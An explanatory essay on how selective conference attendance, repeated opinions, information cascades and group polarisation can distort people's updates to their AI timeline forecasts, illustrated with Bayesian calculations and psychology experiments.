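# Selection effects and social immersion as sources of bias in AI timeline updates

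## What an AI timeline update is, and when it is biased

An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone. People may update their timelines because a new model comes out, an argument persuades them, or they spend a week among people who all expect the milestone sooner than they do. In the last case, it is hard to tell how much of the update reflects evidence about AI and how much reflects social influence.

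A hypothetical forecaster, who reappears in later sections, attends a three-day, invitation-only conference on AI. She arrives with a median of 2034, meaning she sees a 50% chance that AI will outperform people at nearly all non-physical work by the end of that year. She spends the three days in talks and at long dinners, often with staff of AI companies, and leaves with a median of 2030. Her four-year update may reflect what she learned about AI, but she may also have absorbed the mood of the conference, and the two can feel much the same to her.

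### Timelines, milestones and forecasters

A timeline forecast spreads probability over many years, and a single year such as 2034 only summarizes it. Two people with the same median can disagree a good deal about how likely earlier and later years are. On Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, forecasters in February 2026 gave on average a 25% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. An update is any change in a forecast after new information or a new argument, even if the median stays the same.

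A forecast can depend more on the milestone, meaning the defined capability being forecast, than on the forecaster. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question asked when machines, without human help, would be able to do every task to a higher standard than people and at a lower cost. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. Another asked when machines could do the same for every occupation, and the 50% date was 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two questions describe nearly the same event, but the answers are 69 years apart.

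Grace and colleagues do not know why the occupations and tasks questions produced different dates. The occupations question came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Phrasing also affected forecasts of the same milestone. The 50% date for the tasks milestone was 17 years away when respondents named a year for a given probability, but 34 years away when they named a probability for a given year.

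Definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. People with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still often reach very different timelines, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and staff checked. But differing definitions can make a conference-goer seem to have updated when she hasn't. If the speakers use "AGI" for something easier than her own milestone, such as an AI that handles most software work, she can come home giving 2030 as her date without having changed her mind, because that date is for their milestone and not hers.

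Studies of AI timelines often compare domain experts, who are chosen for their knowledge of the subject whatever their forecasting record, with superforecasters, who are generalists with top records in forecasting tournaments. For example, METR (2025), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a pilot survey of eight domain experts and ten superforecasters. The best-known superforecasters come from the Good Judgment Project, which won a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The project put the top 2% of its first-year forecasters into elite teams, which then outperformed every other group (Association for Psychological Science, *Superforecasters*). The questions concerned geopolitical events months to a year away, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, so success on them is fairly weak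 evidence of skill at predicting when a technology will arrive decades from now.

Experts and superforecasters currently have similar AI timelines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that defined AGI, roughly, as affordable AI that beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both dates are well over a decade later than the Metaculus forecast from February 2026, which used a different definition and came from a different group of forecasters.

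### How far evidence should move a forecast

Bayes' rule states how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. If the conference-goer's median is 2034, she might give her milestone a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, or odds of 3 to 7. A median of 2030 means a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1. To move from the first to the second, she needs a likelihood ratio of 7/3, which means that everything she saw and heard over the three days, taken together, has to be about 2.3 times as probable if the milestone arrives by the end of 2030 as if it arrives later.

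That figure is not very demanding. Suppose a researcher tells her about an unpublished result, and she would have a 60% chance of hearing such news if the milestone were coming by 2030 and a 40% chance if it were not. The ratio is 1.5, so her probability rises from 30% to 39%. A second, unrelated result of the same strength would raise it to 49%, nearly the full increase. But if the second speaker is only repeating the first speaker's news, the ratio for the second telling is close to 1, and she should stay at 39%.

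A further rule concerns what she should expect before she leaves home. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, derives it in a few lines from the definition of conditional probability:

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

A person's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose someone at 30% thinks there is an 80% chance that a conference will raise her probability to 35%. In the other 20% of cases, it must fall to 10%, because 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 10 = 30. If she expects her probability to rise whatever happens, her own beliefs imply that 30% is too low. She already has the reasons she foresees for raising it, so she should have raised it already.

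It can be reasonable to expect your next update to go in a particular direction, though people sometimes claim that it never is. In the example just given, she can predict a rise with 80% confidence, and a small chance of a large fall balances the likely rise. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, argues that this pattern is common, including in forecasts of what year something will happen. Those forecasts tend to have a long tail of late dates, so most new evidence should move the average date a little earlier, while a rare surprise moves it much later. A run of small moves towards earlier dates is therefore poor evidence of bias.

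The rule does limit how likely a large shift can be. Joe Carlsmith (2023) writes in *Predictable updating about AI risk* that nobody should think there is more than a 1-in-x chance that their probability will grow x-fold. Going from 30% to 50% multiplies her probability by 5/3, so before the conference she can give that outcome a chance of at most 60%. If she knows that nearly every guest with her starting view comes home at 50% or more, year after year, she has reason to put her own chance of doing so above 60%, which would break the rule.

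A conference-goer who expects the event to move her timeline towards 2030 should not necessarily move it in advance. Carlsmith describes someone with a phobia of flying, who knows that a crash will seem much more likely once they are on the plane. That person should not raise their estimate now. The conference-goer has to decide whether her case is similar. If she expects the shift because the other guests know things she can already guess at, she should update before the conference. If she expects it because three days with those guests would shift anyone's estimate, she should keep her current estimate and discount the shift when it comes.

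Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, use the same mathematics to build a test that can be applied without judging how strong the evidence was. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p). For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Suppose the conference-goer's probability rises from 30% to 50%, then returns to 30% when she is back among her usual colleagues. Her total movement is 0.08, but she is no more certain than when she started. Her initial uncertainty is 0.21, so three such round trips produce more movement (0.24) than a Bayesian would expect in total by the time she learned the answer.

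The test works on averages, so one trip can't prove bias. Applied to more than 3,000 tournament forecasters and nearly 300 geopolitical events, the test showed that beliefs moved about 20% more than the gain in certainty justified. The evidence people get at a conference may make this worse, since a remark over coffee is a weak signal. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets.

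### What could have moved the conference-goer

Part of the four-year change may reflect new information. She may have seen an unpublished result or heard an argument she had never thought through. Updating on either is legitimate, even if she heard the argument in a hotel bar from someone with a stake in it, provided she takes that stake into account.

Some may come from the guest list. The people she met were not a random sample of those who know about AI, because organisers invite people who find the subject urgent, and people who expect nothing for fifty years have less reason to come. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when something related to the question filters which people or statements one encounters. Surveys have the same problem. AI Impacts judges that several of the groups that answered past surveys on human-level AI probably over-represent people who expect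 it soon. If nine guests in ten would have said "about 2030" whether or not 2030 is right, hearing them say so has a likelihood ratio near 1. The next section models this formally. But people who work with AI every day may both expect it sooner and know more about it, so a forecaster who ignored them altogether would discard evidence.

The rest may come from pressure and repetition. By the third evening she has heard the same date a dozen times from people she likes and hopes will keep inviting her. Social immersion, which is a period spent mainly among people who share a view, can make each repetition feel like confirmation. A reader's comment under the essay *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* describes someone who hears one acquaintance after another announce a new belief, never learns what evidence started it, shifts their own belief a little each time, and overshoots. The remedy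 in that case is to undo some of the shift, since extrapolating the trend would make the error worse.

A single conversation can supply all of this. An engineer, whom the organisers invited partly for his enthusiasm, shows her a real result at dinner. The table agrees that it settles the matter, and by breakfast four people have mentioned it to her. She should update on the result by its ratio of 1.5 and very little on the rest, but she experienced them together and can't easily separate their effects. Her update is biased to the extent that who was there and how often they spoke moved her further, or less far, than the evidence warranted.

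### A biased process and a wrong result

None of this settles whether 2030 is a good forecast, because a person can reach the right date for bad reasons. Epoch AI, a research group, examined how one survey's forecasts for 2025 had turned out. It described the respondents, in simplified terms, as junior AI professionals, half of whom expected human-level AI by 2030 and 90% of whom expected it by 2040. They were a heavily skewed sample of informed opinion, yet their median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly about right.

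| | Forecast proves about right | Forecast proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound process** | Elite superforecaster teams share news, question one another and outperform every other group in their tournament. | Invented: a forecaster weighs the public evidence with care and gives a milestone a 10% chance by 2027. It arrives in 2026. |
| **Biased process** | The skewed group that Epoch AI examined forecasts AI research benchmarks about correctly. | Invented: a lecturer moves his median from 2032 to 2050 because colleagues laugh at early dates. The milestone arrives in 2031. |

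A table about decisions in Amstat News (2026) labels the equivalent cells "deserved win" and "bad beat" in the top row, and "dumb luck" and "just deserts" in the bottom row. "Dumb luck" is probably unfair to Epoch AI's respondents, who may have learned something through their interest in AI. "Bad beat" suits the careful forecaster, since things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten.

People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave undergraduates descriptions of medical decisions and monetary gambles, along with how each had turned out. The students understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker, but they still rated the thinking as better when the outcome was good. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) replicated one of the experiments with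 692 online participants, compared with 20 in the original, and found the same bias.

AI progress has lately outrun many forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, members of the public forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. Their median forecast was three hours. On May 8, before the survey had closed, one model was already at three hours and six minutes by METR's figures. Anyone who came home from a conference in these years with a shorter AI timeline is therefore likely to look wise, and it is tempting to credit the conference.

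Social immersion can just as easily push timelines later. In a university department where the senior people regard early dates as hype, they influence who gets hired and who is invited to speak, so a junior researcher who openly predicts 2030 may lose opportunities. A visitor could spend a term there and leave predicting 2045, through the same mechanism that led the conference-goer to 2030. Researchers do sometimes move to later dates. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, resurveyed people who had answered a similar survey in 2016 and found that their combined 50% date for high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076. Those two dates alone cannot show whether the change came from evidence, social influence or chance.

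## How selection and repeated opinions distort an update in theory

On the last morning of the conference, a speaker asks the thirty people in the room when AI will outperform people at nearly all non-physical work. Twenty-four say within five years and six give a later date. The conference-goer arrived thinking there was a 30% chance of this happening within five years, and she wants to know how much the answers should change her estimate. That depends on how the thirty people came to be in the room and how much they had already influenced one another. She can put rough numbers on both, though all the numbers in her calculation are invented.

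### A filtered room

She first needs to know how well opinion in the wider field tracks the truth. Suppose that if the milestone is less than five years away, 40% of people who work on AI would say so, and that if it is further off, 30% would say so anyway. If the thirty are a random sample of the field and made up their minds independently, the binomial formula gives the probability of 24 such answers under each hypothesis:

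P(24 of 30 | within five years) = 593,775 × 0.4²⁴ × 0.6⁶

P(24 of 30 | later) = 593,775 × 0.3²⁴ × 0.7⁶

The number 593,775 counts the ways to choose 24 people from 30. It appears in both lines, so it cancels when she divides one by the other to get the likelihood ratio:

(0.4/0.3)²⁴ × (0.6/0.7)⁶ ≈ 997 × 0.397 ≈ 395

Her prior odds of 3 to 7 become odds of about 169 to 1, and her probability jumps from 30% to 99%.

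This result should make her suspicious. A random sample of thirty would contain about twelve people who said "within five years" if the milestone were near, and about nine if it were not. Twenty-four is far too many in either case. Both hypotheses explain what she saw very poorly, and the formula raises the probability of the one that fits slightly less poorly.

A better explanation is that the conference attracts believers, meaning people who expect the milestone within five years. Suppose they are eight times as likely to attend as everyone else, whether or not they are right. The share of believers she should expect in the room is then

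(8 × 0.4) / (8 × 0.4 + 0.6) ≈ 84% if the milestone is near, and

(8 × 0.3) / (8 × 0.3 + 0.7) ≈ 77% if it is not.

Out of thirty people, she would expect about 25 in the first case and 23 in the second, so observing 24 hardly favours either. The likelihood ratio is (0.842/0.774)²⁴ × (0.158/0.226)⁶, or about 0.88, which lowers her probability from 30% to 27%.

The factor of eight is a guess, and the answer is very sensitive to it. If believers are k times as likely to attend, the likelihood ratio is 395 × ((0.3k + 0.7)/(0.4k + 0.6))³⁰.

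| Believers' likelihood of attending, relative to others | Expected share of believers if the milestone is near | Expected share if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Her probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 40% | 30% | 395 | 99% |
| 2 times | 57% | 46% | 43 | 95% |
| 4 times | 73% | 63% | 4.9 | 68% |
| 8 times | 84% | 77% | 0.88 | 27% |
| 16 times | 91% | 87% | 0.28 | 11% |

At a factor of about 7.5, the show of hands gives her no evidence either way. Above that, it is evidence against an early date, because with such a strong filter she should expect fewer than six dissenters.

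She doesn't know the factor, but she can learn something about it from the room, because a very lopsided room is evidence of a strong filter. Suppose she thinks factors of 2 and 8 are equally likely. With a factor of 8, the chance of exactly 24 believers is about 15% if the milestone is near and 17% if it is not. With a factor of 2, the chances are about 0.5% and 0.01%. Averaging over the two factors gives a likelihood ratio of 0.91 and a 28% probability that the milestone is near, almost the same as if she had been sure the factor was 8.

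The same calculation works for a mostly sceptical group. Suppose she spends a term in a university department where three people out of thirty say "within five years". If she treats them as a random sample, her probability drops from 30% to under 2%. If believers are a quarter as likely as others to work there, her probability should drop only to 25%.

### Whether people correct for the filter

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested whether people who know about a filter allow for it, in an experiment at the University of Bonn. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned more the closer their estimate was to the average of the six. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess, and hid the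 others unless it needed them to make up a minimum of three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could start.

In one task, participants who followed their first number saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, so a participant could count each as 70, its expected value, and get an average of 110. The median answer was 110 among the 38 people in a control group who saw the 70s on their screens, and 120 among the 74 people who had to think of the hidden numbers themselves.

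Enke measured this selection neglect on a scale where 0 means a fully correct answer and 1 means averaging only the visible numbers. Over eight tasks, the filter raised neglect by about 0.4 to 0.6. That figure mostly averages over two groups, since 60% of participants were best described as either fully correct or fully neglectful. Practice did not help, even when participants learned the right answer after each round.

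People seem to have neglected the hidden numbers because they never thought of them. Neglect rose when Enke made the visible numbers harder to average, even though the hidden ones were just as easy to infer as before. It fell by about half when a line on the screen reminded people to consider what they could not see.

A conference-goer is in a harder position than these participants because nobody tells her how attendees were selected, and she is busy following the talks. But she has weeks afterwards to think about who was missing, whereas participants spent less than a minute on each task.

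People also neglect selection when they learn from one another's results. In an investment game in *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024), players could study the outcomes of other people's investments, and they showed strong selection neglect. The neglect was worse when the other players were more sophisticated, presumably because people who judge projects well make fewer bad investments, so fewer bad outcomes are visible.

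### Thirty opinions from a few sources

The calculation so far assumes that each of the thirty formed a view independently. If ten of them hold theirs because of the same essay, those ten opinions rest on one source, and she would be double counting if she treated them as separate evidence.

Statisticians describe the loss with an effective sample size. Suppose n people each make an estimate with variance σ², and the errors of any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of m fully independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that the group is worth:

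effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Thirty people whose opinions have a correlation of 0.3 count as about 3.1 independent opinions (30/9.7). Three hundred people would count as 3.3, and adding more could never raise the number above 1/ρ, which is 3.33. With a correlation of 0.1, the thirty would count as 7.7.

In the version with no filter, she reached 99%. If thirty people's opinions are worth only 3.1 independent ones, then the 24 believers and six others count as about 2.5 and 0.6. The likelihood ratio falls from 395 to about 1.9, and her final probability falls to 44%. Scaling the counts this way is exact for estimates with bell-shaped errors but only approximate for yes-or-no answers.

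The formula assumes that everyone is equally accurate and that every pair has the same correlation. In a real community, five colleagues from one company may share nearly all their errors with each other and almost none with an economist, in which case the economist's view deserves far more than a sixth of the weight. The correlation also has to be between people's errors, not their answers, since two people may agree because both are right. The formula allows for errors that the thirty happen to share, but not for how they were chosen. If the organisers invited mainly people who expect early dates, the average is too early however many independent opinions it contains, so she needs to correct for selection as well.

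### Information cascades

People can end up repeating one another even if they all reason well. In an information cascade, people follow earlier opinions and so stop adding their own information. Banerjee (*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, 1992) and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, 1992) worked out the idea independently.

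Suppose the thirty people answer the speaker's question one at a time, and each can say only "soon" or "later". They all start by thinking the two answers are equally likely. Each person has one private clue, which points to the correct answer 60% of the time. Each also hears every earlier answer, but not the clue behind it.

1. Ann goes first and has only her clue, so her answer reveals it. Suppose she says "soon".
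2. Bob knows what Ann's clue was. If his own also points to "soon", he says "soon". If it points to "later", the two clues cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. Carol has now heard "soon" twice. Ann's clue certainly pointed that way and Bob's probably did, which together outweigh any clue of Carol's. She says "soon" whatever her clue is.
4. Dan realises that Carol would have said "soon" in any case, so her answer tells him nothing. He is in the position she was in and says "soon" too, as does everyone after him.

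If Ann and Bob give different answers, Carol learns nothing from them and the process starts again with her. But a cascade usually begins soon. If each clue is right 60% of the time, there is a 76% chance that one has begun by the time Carol speaks, and after ten people the chance that none has begun is below 0.1%.

If p is the probability that a clue is right, the cascade settles on the correct answer with probability p(p + 1)/(2(1 − p + p²)). For p = 0.6, that is 63%, barely better than the 60% each person would get alone. If the thirty people had shared their clues and gone with the majority, they would have been right about 86% of the time.

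Now suppose the conference-goer, still at 30%, hears thirty people in a row say "soon". If she treats their answers as independent evidence, the likelihood ratio is 1.5³⁰, or about 190,000. But only Ann's and Bob's answers carried information. The chance that both say "soon" is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 if "soon" is right and 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 if it is wrong. The correct ratio is therefore about 1.7, which raises her estimate to 42%.

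A cascade breaks easily because it rests on so little information. A later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), shows that one new public clue, no stronger than the one each person already holds, can be enough to end it. It also shows that a slightly better-informed first speaker can make matters worse. If everyone knows that Ann's clue is a little more reliable than theirs, Bob follows her without tossing a coin, and the whole room then depends on her clue. A conference that opens with its most famous forecaster runs this risk. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, avoided it by voting in reverse order of seniority.

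If each person in the same model has to do some work to get a clue, Ann does it and nobody else does, however little work it takes, because one more clue could not outweigh hers. Forming a view of AI timelines from scratch can take weeks, so this version may be more realistic than the one in which clues take no effort.

The simple model depends heavily on people giving coarse answers. If the thirty people stated probabilities, someone whose clue pointed to "later" would give a lower number than someone whose clue pointed to "soon". The next speaker could then work out what the clue had been, and cascades usually wouldn't form. Banerjee's model is an exception because people choose from a continuous range but gain only if they pick the exact right value. A near miss is worthless, so copying an earlier choice is better than adjusting it slightly. Forecasting a date is different because a forecast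 that is off by one year is better than one that is off by ten.

Cascades are therefore a better model of a show of hands, or of people describing themselves as having "short timelines", than of a long dinner where guests explain their reasons. Even so, Bikhchandani and colleagues find that wrong cascades can survive if asking for reasons takes even a little effort, because at some point copying the last speaker becomes easier than questioning them.

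### Repeated averaging

At dinner, people talk, adjust their views and talk again, rather than answering once in a fixed order. The statistician Morris DeGroot published the usual model of this in 1974. In each round, everyone replaces their estimate with a weighted average of their own and those of the people they listen to.

*Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát, 2021) uses the model to study when discussion improves a group's estimate. It explains that, under broad conditions, the group converges on a weighted average of its members' initial estimates. A person's weight depends on how many people listen to them and how closely. Stubborn people gain influence because others move towards them while they barely move.

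Suppose that at a table of three, the host expects the milestone in 2028, the conference-goer in 2034 and an economist in 2046. The host listens only to the conference-goer, the economist listens only to the host, and the conference-goer listens to both. Each gives equal weight to every forecast they hear and to their own.

| | Host | Conference-goer | Economist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2028 | 2034 | 2046 |
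| After round 1 | 2031 | 2036 | 2037 |
| After round 2 | 2033.5 | 2034.7 | 2034 |
| Eventually | 2034 | 2034 | 2034 |

If the three began with equally good and independent information, the best forecast is the plain average, 2036. The conference-goer reaches it after one round, when she has heard everyone, and she should stop updating then. But in the second round she hears 2031 from the host and 2037 from the economist, treats both as new information, and moves to 2034.7. Her own original forecast has half the weight in the host's 2031, and the host's original forecast has half the weight in the economist's 2037. The host's original forecast now has 44% of the weight in her forecast, when it should have a third.

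Over many rounds, the weights settle at 4/9 for the host, 3/9 for the conference-goer and 2/9 for the economist. The host has the most influence because both of the others listen to him, though he knows no more than they do. The conference-goer ends the evening with the same estimate she began with, 2034, and would probably say that the conversation had not affected her. Her update is still biased, because what the three knew together should have moved her estimate to 2036.

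In *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) use the term "persuasion bias" for this failure to allow for repetition. In their model, the bias makes a person's influence depend on how well connected they are as well as on how accurate they are. It also causes people's opinions on many separate issues to line up along a single spectrum. At an AI conference, a person's view on timelines could then come to predict their views on risk and policy.

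Brandts, Giritligil and Weber (2015), in *An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks*, tested the model on 144 students in Barcelona. They put the students in groups of four and gave each student a noisy private clue to an unknown number. Over sixteen rounds, the students passed estimates along fixed links. They could see a diagram of the network and were paid for accuracy.

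In one network, everyone had the same number of links, and the four clues ended up with roughly equal weight. In the other, lopsided network, persuasion bias predicts weights of 38%, 7%, 19% and 36%, and the researchers estimated about 36%, 7%, 22% and 34%. People who reasoned perfectly would have given each clue 25%.

The fit is impressive, but no group reached complete agreement. In an earlier experiment by another team, by contrast, people who listened to many others also gained influence, as if the group credited them with being well informed. Brandts and colleagues reran the same network with 76 new students and again found weights closer to persuasion bias. They also describe an experiment by Enke and Zimmermann on correlation neglect, the tendency to treat opinions from a common source as independent. Many participants gave too much weight to information that reached them through several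 channels.

DeGroot's model, in which people only average their forecasts, probably understates how far a like-minded group can move. In the model, a group can never leave the range of forecasts it started with. *Opinion Network Modeling and Experiment* (Gabbay, 2019) points out that if influence is also symmetric, the group's mean does not move at all. Yet in experiments, like-minded groups often finish with a more extreme average than they began with, so they must be doing something besides averaging.

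### If the people in the room know more

The filtered-room calculation assumed that believers are more likely to attend whether or not they are right. A defender of the conference would object that people who work with AI every day may know more about it as well as expect the milestone sooner.

According to AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to enter the field, so its experts probably predict human-level AI too early. In a collection of past predictions, the median date given by people working specifically on AGI was about two decades earlier than that given by other AI researchers. AI Impacts attributed much of that gap to bias but conceded that expertise was hard to rule out. Expertise looks like a more plausible explanation now that AI has advanced faster than many forecasts predicted.

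Private evidence changes one number in the calculation. With a filter of eight, the conference-goer expected 84% of the room to say "within five years" if the milestone was near and 77% if it was not. If many of the guests have seen unpublished results, and would have given up their early dates had those results been disappointing, the 77% might fall to 60%. The likelihood ratio for 24 out of 30 then becomes (0.84/0.60)²⁴ × (0.16/0.40)⁶, or about 13, and her probability rises from 30% to 85%.

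That assumes the guests saw different results. If they are mostly relying on the same few results, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the shortcut from earlier cuts the ratio to about 1.3 and leaves her at 36%. So the same show of hands can justify anything from a slight fall to a very large rise. To narrow this range, she has to find out how many of the 24 would have answered differently if the milestone were further away, and how many learned what they know from one another.

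She can avoid some of this by asking for arguments instead of dates. If an engineer explains why a certain method should keep improving, she can check the reasoning herself, and the engineer's enthusiasm does not weaken it. She loses this advantage when the argument depends on something she has to take on trust, such as a result she cannot see. The guest list also affects which arguments she hears. Twenty-four people who expect an early date will mostly offer reasons for an early date, and each reason may be sound. Enke's participants also handled the numbers on their screens well, but went wrong because they forgot about the numbers they weren't shown. Before she decides how much to update on the whole set of arguments, she should judge each one on its merits and look for the best replies from people who were not invited.

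## Experiments on like-minded discussion and face-to-face persuasion

When people who lean the same way discuss a question, their average opinion often moves further in that direction. Psychologists call this group polarisation, and averaging alone does not explain it. If it happens with AI timelines, conference guests whose average forecast for the milestone is 2030 when they arrive could leave with an average of 2029, even if nobody brought new evidence.

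### From the risky shift to group polarisation

The research began with a master's thesis at MIT, Stoner's *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk* (1961). Participants advised imaginary people choosing between a safe option and a risky but more rewarding one. In a typical item, an electrical engineer with a secure, modestly paid job has an offer from a new company that may fail. Participants gave the lowest chance of the company's success at which they would tell him to accept. They answered alone, then discussed each case as a group. The groups tended to accept lower chances of success than their members had on average beforehand, a result that became known as the risky shift.

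Wallach, Kogan and Bem (1962), in *Group Influence on Individual Risk Taking*, used twelve such dilemmas to test whether people were simply going along with the group in public. The answers people gave privately after the discussion had shifted as much as the group decisions, and the shift was still there two to six weeks later.

In *Discussion arguments, information about others' responses, and risky shift*, Myers, Wong and Murdoch had small groups of students discuss six dilemmas for three minutes each. On the three where students already leaned towards risk, those who discussed only the arguments lowered the minimum chance of success they would accept from 3.3 in 10 to 2.7. On the three where students leaned towards caution, the minimum rose from 7.1 to 7.5. The risky shift was therefore one case of a more general pattern, in which discussion strengthens whatever tendency is already there.

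This early work is weak evidence for claims about forecasts. Belovicz and Finch (1971), in *A Critical Analysis of the "Risky Shift" Phenomenon*, pointed out that it rested almost entirely on one questionnaire. In a later experiment, *Dichotomous choices on life-dilemma problems, subjective expected utility, and the group shift*, discussion shifted the lowest acceptable probability but barely affected whether people said yes or no to the risk. The questionnaire also measures how much risk people find acceptable, which is a preference, rather than how likely they think the company is to succeed, which would be closer to a timeline forecast.

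Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni extended the finding to attitudes in 1969. They studied 140 male secondary school students, according to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization in Psychology*. The students rated statements about Charles de Gaulle and about Americans on a seven-point scale, discussed them in small groups until they agreed on a rating, and then rated them again alone. After the discussion, they liked de Gaulle more and Americans less. *Group-Induced Extremization*, by Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, collects the averages from this and similar experiments.

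| Group and topic | Scale | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| French students on de Gaulle | −3 to +3 | 0.90 | 1.18 |
| French students on Americans | −3 to +3 | −0.61 | −1.09 |
| More prejudiced groups on race relations | −9 to +9 | −1.10 | −3.01 |
| Less prejudiced groups on race relations | −9 to +9 | 2.94 | 3.41 |

These shifts are 3% to 11% of the scale's length. They are real but modest, and there is no sensible way to convert them into years on a timeline.

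Lamm and colleagues also noticed that a group's average can become more extreme without anyone in it becoming more extreme. In their example, four people start at +5, +2, +1 and −2 on a scale from −5 to +5, so their average is 1.5. If the dissenter moves to 0 and the others stay put, the average rises to 2. They argued that such shifts by a minority explained much, but not all, of the early results.

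The conference-goer arrived with a median of 2034, later than most of the other guests. If she leaves with 2030 and they have not moved, she has given in to the majority, but group polarisation in the stricter sense has not occurred. Polarisation would require guests who already said 2030 to start saying 2029. Someone who surveyed only the room's average before and after could not tell which had happened.

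By 1986, few psychologists doubted that group polarisation happened, but they disagreed about why. That year, Daniel Isenberg published *Group Polarization: A Critical Review and Meta-Analysis*, which pooled 33 independent effects from 21 articles. The articles tested two rival explanations, that people shift because of the arguments they hear and that they shift because they learn where others stand. Isenberg concluded that both processes were at work, though arguments tended to have the larger effect.

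### Arguments or comparison with others

The first explanation, which Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur developed, is that people hear new arguments. Each person knows some of the arguments on a question, and members of a like-minded group mostly know arguments for the same side. When they share these arguments, everyone ends up with more reasons for the view they already held.

The other explanation is social comparison. People like to think they are a little ahead of the average in whatever direction their group admires. When they find out that others are as far along as they are, they move further to get ahead again. At an AI conference, a guest who thought 2031 was a bold forecast may find it is ordinary there and start saying 2029.

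*The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* (Brauer, Judd and Gliner, 1995) describes evidence for both accounts. People who read new arguments without learning anyone's position shifted, as the first account predicts. People who saw only the distribution of others' answers, with no discussion, also shifted, as the second predicts.

Myers and colleagues tried to separate the effect of hearing others' positions from the effect of hearing their arguments in one experiment, with ten groups in each of three conditions. Some groups stated their answers in turn without giving reasons, some discussed the arguments but were told not to reveal their answers, and the rest did both. The researchers added the shift towards risk on the risky items to the shift towards caution on the cautious ones. The total was 0.33 for positions alone, 0.96 for arguments alone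 and 0.53 for both.

The differences between the conditions were not statistically significant, though those figures seem to favour arguments. Oddly, the groups with both kinds of information moved less than the groups that discussed only the arguments. The two kinds of information were also imperfectly separated, since it is hard for people to discuss arguments without revealing their positions. People who had discussed only arguments could guess the others' answers slightly better than chance, and they revised their estimate of the average student's view by about as much as people who had heard the answers.

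Conversely, people who see only others' positions may start thinking of reasons for them. Burnstein and Vinokur tested this in 1975. People who saw others' choices shifted their own if they then had time to think about the same problem, but not if the experimenters had them think about a different one. This suggests that a show of hands can change people's views by prompting them to think of arguments themselves.

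Both accounts predict that a meeting where most people expect AI soon will make them expect it even sooner, but they differ on what would happen if the organisers changed the format.

| Change to the meeting | If arguments cause the shift | If comparison causes the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Guests see a show of hands and hear no reasons | Little change, unless they think up reasons themselves | Earlier forecasts |
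| Guests read the same arguments at home, with no sign of who agrees | Earlier forecasts | Little change |
| Guests already know one another's arguments but not one another's dates | Little change | Earlier forecasts, if others are bolder than they thought |
| Organisers supply equally good arguments for later dates | Little or no shift | Earlier forecasts, if guests still admire early dates |

It would help the conference-goer to know whether their timeline shifted because of a new argument or because a forecast of 2034 now feels unfashionable, since only the argument is evidence.

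People can mislead a group by honestly sharing true information. Bauer and Haret (2026), in *You All Need to Hear This*, model people who hold separate pieces of evidence and speak up only when they disagree with the majority. In their example, there are five pieces of evidence for the better option and four for the worse one, and each of three people starts with three pieces. Two of them favour the better option. The third disagrees and reveals two pieces of evidence for the worse one, and all three then support it. Nobody has reasoned badly, but once everyone agrees, nobody has a reason to speak, so some of the evidence for the better option never comes out. A larger group is better protected than a dinner table of three or four, because enough supporters of the better option are likely to remain after such a reversal to bring out the missing evidence and win the others back.

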